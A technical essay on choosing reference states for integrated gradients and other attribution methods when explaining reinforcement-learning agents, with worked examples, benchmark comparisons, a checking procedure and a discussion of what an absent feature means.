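Take the hypothetical agent whose preference for braking is 0.2 × speed − 0.1 × gap. At 15 metres per second with a gap of 8 metres, its preference is 2.2. Speed ranks first with an all-zero reference, and the gap ranks first if the reference is the average visited state, with a speed of 20 and a gap of 50. The table shows the agent's preference and action after the tester removes one feature:

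| Replacement values | Speed removed (top with the zero reference) | Gap removed (top with the average reference) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −0.8, keeps speed | 3.0, brakes |
| Averages | 3.2, brakes | −2.0, keeps speed |

A tester who replaces features with zeros will conclude that the zero reference gave the better ranking, and one who replaces them with averages will conclude that the average reference did. This happens with any weighted sum, because replacing xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is the integrated-gradients attribution with r as the reference. So no other reference can beat r in a test that uses r as the replacement.

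*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for whole methods. For a linear model, integrated gradients and a few related methods get the best possible deletion score if the tester replaces features with zeros. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, plain gradients get the best score, because the noise changes the output by half the feature's weight on average, whatever the feature's value.

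Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion rankings depended heavily on what replaced the deleted parts of the image. Insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. They think insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly turn such an image back into something the network recognises.

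A good replacement should remove information without making the input unrealistic, and none of the standard replacements tested did both. An image designed to leave the network's last internal layer at zero did better. But that image is itself a reference defined by the network, so testing with it would probably favour explanations that use a similar reference.

### Comparisons on images and tables

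*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared references on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replacing the top-ranked pixels with either average or blurred values. References drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did well. So did a blurred copy of the photograph, especially when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. The article raises the question of whether the noise reference would similarly benefit from a test that used noise.

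A second test removed a whole box of pixels around the centre of the attributions. All the references scored about the same, and only slightly better than random attributions. This may be because the main object is usually near the middle of a photograph.

*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* ran deletion tests on five tabular datasets with 11 to 561 features. It replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell. As references, constant values, averages and noise centred on the record often did well. Uniform noise and the most distant record in the data often did no better than a random control.

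Uniform noise did well on photographs but badly on tables. The paper suggests that uniform draws may fall outside the real data when features have very different distributions. An agent's record of speeds, flags and distances is likely to have the same problem. The good result for constants does not support using raw zeros, because the paper standardised its continuous features first, making zero their average.

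A test can avoid replacement values by measuring whether explanations help with a practical task. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) used tasks such as working out which feature to change to get a different decision. An all-zero reference generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum, but both were often close to random guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did much better, probably because these tasks depend on how the model behaves near the observed input. The paper concludes that nobody can know the right reference in advance without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

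### Does measuring lost reward help?

Tests on agents have the same weakness. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard set of tests for explanations of agents, including agents with structured observations. One test replaces the features that an explanation ranks as important with filler values such as zeros, then checks how often the agent still chooses the same action.

The environments include Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and a commercial basketball game with 520 numbers in each observation. Replacing a feature with zero has very different effects in these games. A cart balancing its pole is already close to zero on every feature, so the replacement changes little. In Lunar Lander, setting the height to zero makes a spacecraft high above the ground appear level with the pad. Some entries in the basketball game identify players, so a zero there may stand for a particular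 player.

Many researchers measure lost reward instead of changed actions. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a common test, in which the tester perturbs the features that an explanation ranks as critical and measures how much worse the agent performs. Reward matters more to users than a raw score does, but the tester still has to choose the replacement values. In the braking example, an agent shown a gap of 0 still brakes and loses no reward, but one shown a gap of 50 metres keeps its speed and may crash.

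Lost reward can also be the wrong measure when the attribution explains the agent's action. At the junction where both roads were equally long, the arrow determined which way the car turned but did not affect its expected return. A reward test would score the arrow as unimportant, although it fully explains the turn.

The tester also has to decide how long to hide a feature. When Beechey and colleagues attribute expected return, they assume the agent lacks the feature only in the current state and observes everything afterwards. This suits explaining a single decision. Hiding the feature for a whole episode tests how much the agent depends on it in general, but can make the agent fail whichever feature the tester picks, as happened with Engelhardt and colleagues' hopping robot. Hiding it for one step, however, may not reduce the return if the agent can recover from a single bad action.

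*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) looks for features that let an agent earn its usual reward when it sees only masked observations. This can show that those features are sufficient for good performance, but not which reference best explains a particular action.

*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) scores explanations without removing anything. It finds the action to which each feature contributes most, takes a vote among the features near the agent, and counts how often the winning action matches the agent's real one. The tester needs no replacement value, but must know the game well enough to decide which features count as near. The score may also fail to distinguish two references. With both the zero and the average reference in the braking example, one feature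 supports braking and the other opposes it, so the vote is tied.

### When the right answer is known

Some tests use models simple enough for researchers to calculate the correct attributions, but they must choose a reference first. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of such tests, calculates the correct attributions relative to zero by default, because people typically consider zero neutral. A method that uses another reference could get a low score even if its arithmetic is correct.

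*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) used simulated tables with known feature effects and found that attribution methods disagreed mainly because they used different references. Standardising continuous features and one-hot encoding categories generally gave the most accurate attributions. The features in these simulations were uncorrelated and did not interact, so the results may not carry over to agents that respond to combinations such as speed and distance.

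Mamalakis and colleagues regard attribution as ill-defined until someone states the reference. Their results on a climate network support this. For each of the four references they tried, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps when both used that reference. Someone who compared integrated gradients using a zero reference with DeepSHAP using the 1850–1880 average could easily blame the methods for a difference that came from the references.

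The close match is probably due in part to the task, which was nearly linear. But the advice to compare methods using the same reference applies to agents too. It can be difficult to follow because some methods, such as multiplying each input by its gradient, have a reference built in.

### Three kinds of question in the Lorenz-63 system

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* reports the most careful test of this kind, using the Lorenz-63 system, whose zero state turned out to be a poor reference. The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to forecast the system's three variables 0.25 time units ahead from their current values. The forecasts were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9999 on test data.

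Because the governing equations are known, the researchers could calculate exactly how a small change in each variable affects the true forecast, without using the network. They turned these exact gradients into three benchmark explanations:

- the gradient itself, which measures how sensitive the forecast is to each variable
- the gradient multiplied by the variable's value, which implicitly uses zero as the reference
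- integrated gradients from a chosen reference, computed with the exact gradients

They then compared seven explanation methods with each benchmark at 500 points. Four scores measured whether the signs matched (leaving out the weakest quarter of effects), whether the most important variable was the same, whether all three variables were in the same order, and whether the attribution sizes were correlated.

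The methods split into three groups, one for each benchmark. Plain gradients matched the first. Methods with a built-in reference matched the second, and integrated gradients and Shapley values matched the third. Signs were a weak test because the equations largely fix them, but sizes separated the groups clearly:

| Score | Against the matching benchmark | Against a mismatched benchmark |
|---|---|---|
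| Share of signs that agree | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation of sizes | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The size correlations for matching benchmarks leave out one variant that ignores evidence against the prediction.

A correlation of 0.2 with the wrong benchmark doesn't mean a method is faulty, because the two measure different things. The scores also can't show which reference to use within the third group. When the researchers moved the reference for integrated gradients from the mean to an extreme state on the left wing of the butterfly, importance almost vanished near that state and grew towards the right wing. They consider both results correct.

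A low score can also come from the network rather than the explanation method, because the method explains what the network learned and the benchmark describes the real system. Agreement between the two was worst in the stable parts of the system, where the forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if it responds to the variables in the wrong way. Similarly, an agent can earn a high reward while relying on features its designers did not expect.

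Researchers have the agent's policy, so they can compute integrated gradients from any reference as precisely as they like. But a benchmark would not show which comparison the user wants.

### A procedure for checking references

Tests can still rule out unsuitable references and show which conclusions depend on the choice. A short procedure could have seven steps:

1. Before looking at any attributions, choose several references that fit the question and write down the reasons.
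2. Convert each reference to its original units and check that it could occur. Standardise the features, measure the distance to the nearest logged state, and compare it with the usual distance between neighbouring logged states.
3. Run the policy at each reference and record its action and the explained output.
4. Run it at points along each path. Sudden jumps, or outputs outside the range in the log, suggest that some of the credit comes from unfamiliar states.
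5. Check that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). If the error is more than a few percent, use more points. If the two outputs are nearly equal, compare the error with the output's usual range instead.
6. Repeat the calculation for a copy of the policy with random weights. If the attributions look similar, they may mostly reflect how far each feature is from its reference value.
7. Compare signs and rankings across the references that pass.

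The sixth step uses a standard check that Sarpong and Commey recommend for attribution studies in general. It would help in cases like the crane, where distance got more credit as the trolley moved away from the reference. But similar attributions are only a warning. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that an accurate network and a random one can have matching maps if the informative pixels are also the only ones that vary much.

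The invented agent with preference −1 + p × max(0, v − d) shows how the procedure works. It brakes at 30 metres per second with a car 10 metres ahead. Suppose its log includes empty roads, gaps from 5 to 100 metres and speeds from 10 to 35 metres per second, but no stationary states. The credit for the car adds together its presence and its gap:

| Reference | Could it occur? | Output there | Car's credit | Speed's credit |
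|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Not in this log | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Half a car 20 m ahead, at 25 m/s | No | −0.75 | 1.375 | 0.375 |
| Empty road at 30 m/s | Yes | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Car 40 m ahead, at 30 m/s | Yes | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Car 10 m ahead, at 10 m/s | Yes | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The first two references fail the second step, and the empty road passes it. The empty road's path includes a partly present car, but adding up the car's credit deals with this. The last two references have realistic paths because only the gap or the speed changes.

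Neither the car nor the speed counts against braking with any of the three remaining references, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which of them is used. The ranking of the two features does, because the car explains the braking compared with an empty road or a distant car, and speed explains it compared with driving slowly behind the same car. A user who had tried only the empty road and the distant car would have found that both attribute none of the braking to speed, but only because both have the observed speed. For each feature of interest, the set of references should therefore include at least one in which that feature differs from its observed value.

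### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It covers the model and the output being explained, how features are grouped, the reference, the meaning of an absent feature, and the path or sampling method. It also covers the method's mathematical guarantees, the approximation error, the random-weights check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known ways the method can fail. They count dependence on the reference as a failure only if researchers leave the reference unstated or present their result as the only correct one.

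The paper's one-paragraph example for an image classifier specifies a blurred image as the reference and 200 points on a straight path, with an error below 1 percent compared with 2,000 points. It also gives an insertion score of 0.74 but not the replacement value used in that test, although the paper warns elsewhere that the score depends on it. Reports should include the replacement values with any deletion or insertion score.

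The checklist is for predictive models in general, so a study of an agent should add four details:

| Detail | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Positions relative to the agent's car, with zeros in unused rows | It determines what zero and absence mean |
| Normalisation | Speeds divided by 20, with no running average | It lets readers convert the reference to real units |
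| Source policy | References from test episodes of the final agent | Another version of the agent may visit different states |
| Action contrast | Score for braking minus score for keeping speed | It specifies which alternative the explanation rules out |

The action contrast is easy to overlook because many tools explain only the chosen action. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't show why the agent preferred that action to the others. For example, a clear road may raise the expected reward for both braking and keeping speed. These tools would then credit the clear road for whichever action the agent chose, even if the road had no effect on the choice.

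## Is any reference principled when absence changes what the agent should do?

Two drivers see no car ahead. The one who can see that the road is empty should speed up, and the one who can't see the road should slow down.

Consider an invented agent with a forward sensor. The sensor reports the gap to the car ahead in metres, "clear" if it finds no car, and "no reading" if it has failed. The agent trained with occasional failures, so it has learned how to respond to them. When there is a car ahead, its preference for slowing down over speeding up is

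f = max(−1, 3 − 0.1 × gap)

The preference is −1 on a clear road and +1 when there is no reading. With a car 10 metres ahead it is +2, so the agent slows down.

"Absent" can mean three things here. The object may not be in the world, in which case the sensor reports "clear". The feature may be unknown to the agent, which is what "no reading" means. Or the feature may have its default value, such as the usual gap, say 35 metres. If the reference differs from the observed state only in the sensor's report, integrated gradients gives the report the whole difference in output:

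| Meaning of absence | Report at the reference | Preference there | Credit for "car 10 m ahead" | Credit for "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object not in the world | Clear | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| Feature unknown | No reading | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Feature at its default | Car 35 m ahead | −0.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 |

The last column shows the problem most clearly. The agent speeds up because of the report that the road is clear, but an empty-scene reference gives that report no credit because the reference is identical to the observed state. The report gets the most credit when the reference is a failed sensor.

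Sundararajan and colleagues justified using a reference by noting that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would happen without it. They added that most networks have a natural input at which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image for an image classifier. But removing the car from the road leaves the driving agent with a firm preference for speeding up, not a neutral prediction.

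### Sharing a telephone bill

The mathematics of integrated gradients comes from economics, where a zero reference makes sense. Aumann and Shapley developed the theory in the 1970s for games with very many small players. According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (2009), Billera, Heath and Raanan first applied it in 1978, to telephone charges. Their paper, *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, considers a service that an organisation buys in bulk and many small users pay for. The rates had to be fair and cover all the costs.

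Suppose s hours of calls cost 3s − 0.01s² dollars, so each extra hour costs less than the last. One department makes 75 hours of calls and another makes 25, so the bill is $200. The last hour adds only about $1, so charging everyone $1 an hour would raise $100. The Aumann–Shapley method instead charges the average cost of an extra hour as both departments' use grows in proportion from zero. That average is $2, so the departments pay $150 and $50, which covers the bill. This is integrated gradients with each department's hours as a feature, the cost as the output and no calls as the reference, and completeness here means that the charges add up to the bill.

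In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) explain that cost sharing assumes zero demand costs nothing, extra demand never lowers the cost, the comparison is always with zero demand, and nobody pays a negative share. When people split a bill for calls, they don't need to debate the reference, because everyone knows what making no calls means and it leaves no bill to share.

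An agent has no neutral reference state. With no car ahead, the road agent's preference is −1, which also needs explaining. Subtracting it makes the sums work but leaves it unexplained, just as dividing up the call charges on a shared telephone contract leaves open who should pay the fixed monthly fee.

Cost sharing also assumes that more demand never lowers the total cost, whereas a fast car close behind can make an agent less willing to slow down. This difference undermined part of the original mathematical case for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy their axioms for attribution, relying on a theorem from Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). The theorem assumes non-negative shares, and it leads only to averages over paths on which each feature moves in one direction. Lundstrom and colleagues show that once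 attributions can be negative, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. They repair the result with an extra axiom, which forbids negative attributions if the output never falls as features move from their reference values towards their observed ones. No such axiom can make an empty road a neutral reference in the way that zero demand is.

### The axioms take the reference as given

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that each single out integrated gradients. One set closes another gap in the original argument. Other single paths also treat interchangeable features alike, so symmetry justifies the straight line only with the added condition that a feature's units and zero point make no difference.

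In all four cases, the reference is an input to the method, alongside the model and the observed state. The conditions determine how to divide the difference in output once someone has supplied a reference. The credits of +3 and +1 for the car 10 metres ahead both satisfy every condition, because both come from integrated gradients. The condition on units and zero points comes closest to restricting the reference, but it requires only that the reference change with the encoding.

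Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that defends integrated gradients for measuring how parts of a network affect each other, has the same problem. It lists axioms meant to single out the method, but acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose the baseline. One commenter questioned whether completeness is worth having. Without it, a user could use plain gradients, which need no reference. But if the road agent is 45 metres behind another car, the gradient for that distance is zero, even though the agent speeds up because the distance is so large.

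### What the impossibility theorem proves

The best-known negative result about these axioms, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, limits what a user can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients. Linearity here applies to models that add up a separate term for each feature, and means that a feature's attribution depends only on its own term. Sarpong and Commey misstate the result as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

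Fix an observed state, a feature, a reference and a distance δ. A user wants to know which of two behaviours, A or B, the model shows while the feature stays within δ of its observed value. For example, the output might rise with the feature or fall. The user sees only the attributions but can apply any rule to them. Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of correctly answering A, across all models with behaviour A. Sensitivity is its lowest chance of correctly answering B, across all models with behaviour B. The theorem states that

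specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores ½ on both, so in the worst case no rule beats guessing.

The theorem assumes that the reference, or at least part of a distributional reference, lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question with simple bends elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

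The road agent shows why the theorem holds. Near a gap of 10 metres, its preference for slowing down falls by 0.1 for each extra metre. A faulty agent's preference could instead rise by 0.1 per metre between 8 and 12 metres, then fall to −1 by 50 metres. Both agents have a preference of 2 at 10 metres and −1 at 50. With 50 metres as the reference, the gap gets +3 in both cases, so the attribution doesn't distinguish the faulty agent from the original. Conversely, two agents that behave identically between 8 and 12 metres get different attributions if their preferences differ at 50.

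The theorem applies to every distant reference, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. The +3 is still correct as a comparison between gaps of 10 and 50 metres, but reading it as the effect of one metre more or less is a mistake.

Real agents may behave better than the worst case, but a simpler result in the same paper suggests the problem isn't limited to contrived models. For one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time, for a range of references. For local questions, the paper recommends querying the model directly. It estimates that about 20,000 queries can test whether a sufficiently smooth model is sensitive to small changes in ten features, catching over 90 percent of sensitive models with no false alarms. For the faulty road agent, running the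 policy at a few gaps between 8 and 12 metres would be enough.

Two other negative results have different causes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, because equally good models can rely on different features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a single group of correlated features can make feature-by-feature attribution fail, even for very simple functions, but that attribution to groups can still work. This is another reason to report one total for a car instead of separate credits for its presence and its gap.

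### The reference as part of the question

Merrick and Taly let the person who wants the explanation choose a reference and interpret the attributions relative to it, rather than looking for a neutral, "informationless" reference as others do. On this contrastive view, the attribution depends on the question being asked. It is +3 for "why slow down, compared with a clear road?" and +1 for "why slow down, compared with having no reading?"

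Their case rests on psychological research suggesting that people explain surprising outcomes by contrasting them with normal ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also reads Shapley values as contrastive statements, and traces the idea to Lipton (1990). The idea also has roots in the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory (1986), which holds that an event brings to mind the alternatives people judge it against. If norm theory is right, no single reference can suit all of an agent's decisions, because the normal alternative may be a line of moving cars in rush-hour traffic and an empty lane on a country road at night.

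People usually contrast actions, while a reference is a state, so one question can fit many references. "Why did it slow down instead of speeding up?" could refer to a clear road, a car 60 metres ahead or many other states in which the agent speeds up. Merrick and Taly would compare the decision with a set of relevant cases that had the other outcome, as they did with accepted loan applications, but someone still has to decide which cases are relevant.

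A company can pick the comparison that makes its agent look best whether it chooses the reference freely or uses a supposedly neutral one, but readers are less likely to notice when the reference is presented as neutral. If the company has to state the question its comparison answers, others can at least argue that it is the wrong question.

### Absence as not knowing

Beechey and colleagues treat a feature as absent when the agent doesn't know its value. They credit the feature with the difference that knowing its value makes to the agent's action. This fits the clear road well, because "the road is clear" is information the agent can act on.

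A policy defines the agent's action only when every feature has a value. Anyone explaining the agent must therefore specify how it would behave when some values are unknown, and the explanation depends on what they specify. Suppose two cars at the junction with the road sign both turn right when they can read the whole sign. Without the arrow, the first would turn at random and the second would work out the turn from the distance. In both cases there is a credit of 0.5 to divide. The arrow gets all of it for the first car but only half for the second, although the cars behave identically whenever the sign is readable.

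Beechey and colleagues fill this gap with their average over matching visited states, which can differ from how an agent behaves when it knows that it can't see. Suppose there is a car 10 metres ahead in a fifth of the states the road agent visits, and the road is clear in the rest. After softmax, the agent slows down with probability 0.88 behind the car and 0.27 on a clear road, so the average is

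0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.39

With no reading, the agent slows down with probability 0.73. Its average probability of slowing down is the best prediction for an observer who hasn't seen the road, but a driver in fog should be more careful than that, because hitting a car is much worse than losing a few seconds. The epistemic view is therefore most convincing for agents that trained with missing information and learned how to respond to it.

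### Absence as setting a value

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for an interventional view, on which making a feature absent means setting an input to another value. The paper distinguishes the true features of the world from the inputs an algorithm receives. Changing the input from "car 10 metres ahead" to "clear" changes only what the policy receives, and the car stays on the road. Because the policy's inputs cause its output, an experimenter can measure the effect of this change without knowing how traffic, weather and speed influence each other.

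Janzing and colleagues reject filling in missing values from matching records because this can credit a feature the model doesn't use, such as lifting ability in the hiring example. They conclude that researchers who try to estimate the average over matching records more accurately are estimating the wrong quantity.

The usual reply is that setting inputs independently creates impossible states, such as a "clear" report alongside a camera image of a car. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right approach depends on whether the user wants to know what the model computes or to respect the relationships in the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

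The interventional view explains how to make a feature absent, but not which reference value to give it. Janzing and colleagues accept that it makes sense to ask how responsible an input is only after someone specifies what the input should be instead.

Janzing and colleagues defend using averages as the reference. Suppose the function is x₁ + x₂, each feature is either 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the case being explained. If x₁ is 2 in 90 percent of records and x₂ is 2 in half of them, x₁ gets a credit of 0.1 and x₂ gets 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure of symmetry, because the function treats the two features alike. Janzing and colleagues consider it correct, because x₂ is further from its average. Janzing and colleagues are right if the user wants a comparison with the average, but the intervention itself gives no reason to want one.

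The interventional and contrastive views are therefore compatible. Sarpong and Commey treat "What does feature absence mean?" and "Compared to what?" as separate choices, and each view addresses one of them. A user can ask how the agent's decision differs from the one it would make with a failed sensor, then set the input to "no reading" to find out. The epistemic view conflicts with the interventional one only when the agent has no input for "unknown" and someone has to construct its response.

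### Four demands on a neutral state

Someone who still wants a neutral reference could reasonably demand that

- the state can occur
- it carries no information relevant to the action
- the agent has no preference there
- re-encoding the observation doesn't change which state it is.

*Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the output the same. This property belongs to the whole feature, not to any single value. If the sensor's report matters at all, it can't be irrelevant in this sense, because some reports must affect the agent differently from others. At best, a particular report can meet the demand about information by leaving the estimated danger unchanged. "No reading" does this if sensor failures are unrelated to traffic. If the sensor fails mostly in heavy rain, when cars bunch up, a failure is informative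 about traffic.

None of the obvious candidates for the road agent meets all four demands:

| State | Can it occur? | Uninformative? | No preference? | Unchanged by re-encoding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Yes | No, it shows that speeding up is safe | No (−1) | Yes |
| No reading | Yes | Yes, if failures are random | No (+1) | Yes |
| Car 30 m ahead | Yes | No, it shows where the car is | Yes (0) | Yes |
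| Gap entry set to 0 | Only in a collision | No | No (+3) | No |

Invariance to re-encoding is the easiest requirement to meet. Based on the input-shift argument, it is enough to define the reference by the situation it represents rather than by its numerical values.

The conflict between having no information and having no preference is harder to avoid. Suppose speeding up gains 1 point on a clear road and loses 100 if there is a car close ahead, while slowing down always scores 0. If the probability of a car is q, the expected gain from speeding up is

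(1 − q) − 100q = 1 − 101q

The expected gain is zero when q is 1/101, or about 1 percent. With no reading, the agent knows only how often there is a car. If that is 20 percent of the time, the expected gain is −19.2, so it should clearly slow down. To be indifferent, it would need strong evidence that the road is clear. An uninformed agent is indifferent only if the usual frequency of cars equals the break-even probability, which depends on the cost of a mistake.

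The two demands come together when the alternatives mirror each other. In the cart-and-pole task, let f be the agent's preference for pushing right over pushing left. Reflecting the scene reverses the signs of all four observations, and a symmetric policy then reverses its preference:

f(−s) = −f(s)

At the upright, centred and motionless state, s = 0, so f(0) = −f(0) and therefore f(0) = 0. The state can occur, since every episode starts close to it. Because it is also its own mirror image, the symmetry identifies it however the designers encode the measurements.

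Even here the four demands only nearly agree. The state gives no reason to push one way rather than the other, but it does show that the pole is in no danger of falling. A trained network may also be slightly asymmetric, which a user can check by running the policy in that state. If the agent could choose not to push, it might well prefer that.

Symmetry doesn't help in every balancing task. A pendulum hanging straight down is its own mirror image too, but an agent that applied no torque there would never swing it up. A good deterministic policy therefore has to apply torque in one direction there.

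How neutral a road state is can also depend on which actions are being compared. An empty, straight road with equivalent lanes on both sides is a poor neutral state for explaining why the agent slowed down, but a reasonable one for explaining why it moved left instead of right.

### Can a reference still be wrong?

A reference can be wrong for the question the user asked, even if every reference is right for some question.

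The numbers in a reference may not represent the intended situation. Suppose a user wants to compare a car 10 metres ahead with a clear road, but enters a gap of 0 because there is no gap to measure. The policy treats this as contact and returns 3. The car's credit becomes 2 − 3 = −1, so the nearby car seems to be a reason to speed up. The arithmetic is correct, but the reference is contact rather than a clear road, which would have given the car a credit of +3.

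The agent may also have no meaningful response to the reference. If a user enters a gap of −1 to mean "unknown", the road agent's formula returns 3.1. This value only extends the formula below zero, and it differs from the +1 that the agent learned for a failed sensor. The same problem arises when a trained network receives a code that was not in its training data. Here the question may be sensible, but we can't answer it with this policy and this input.

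A valid state can still be useless as a reference for a particular question. For example, a reference with the same speed as the observation can't show how speed affected the decision. Merrick and Taly also require references to be relevant to the case, which rules out explaining motorway driving by comparison with a parked car, even if the agent often parks.

Using a reference that isn't neutral is not this kind of error, because readers can still use "+3 compared with a clear road" if they know the agent speeds up on a clear road. Neutrality matters only if they want to ignore the comparison and treat the attributions as an account of the whole output.

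People can still disagree about which reference state is relevant. After a near miss, a passenger may want to use a state in which the agent would have braked in time, while an engineer may want to use the state one second earlier. Testing the policy can show that one of them has coded the comparison badly or chosen a state the agent has never encountered, but it can't show which comparison the investigation should make.
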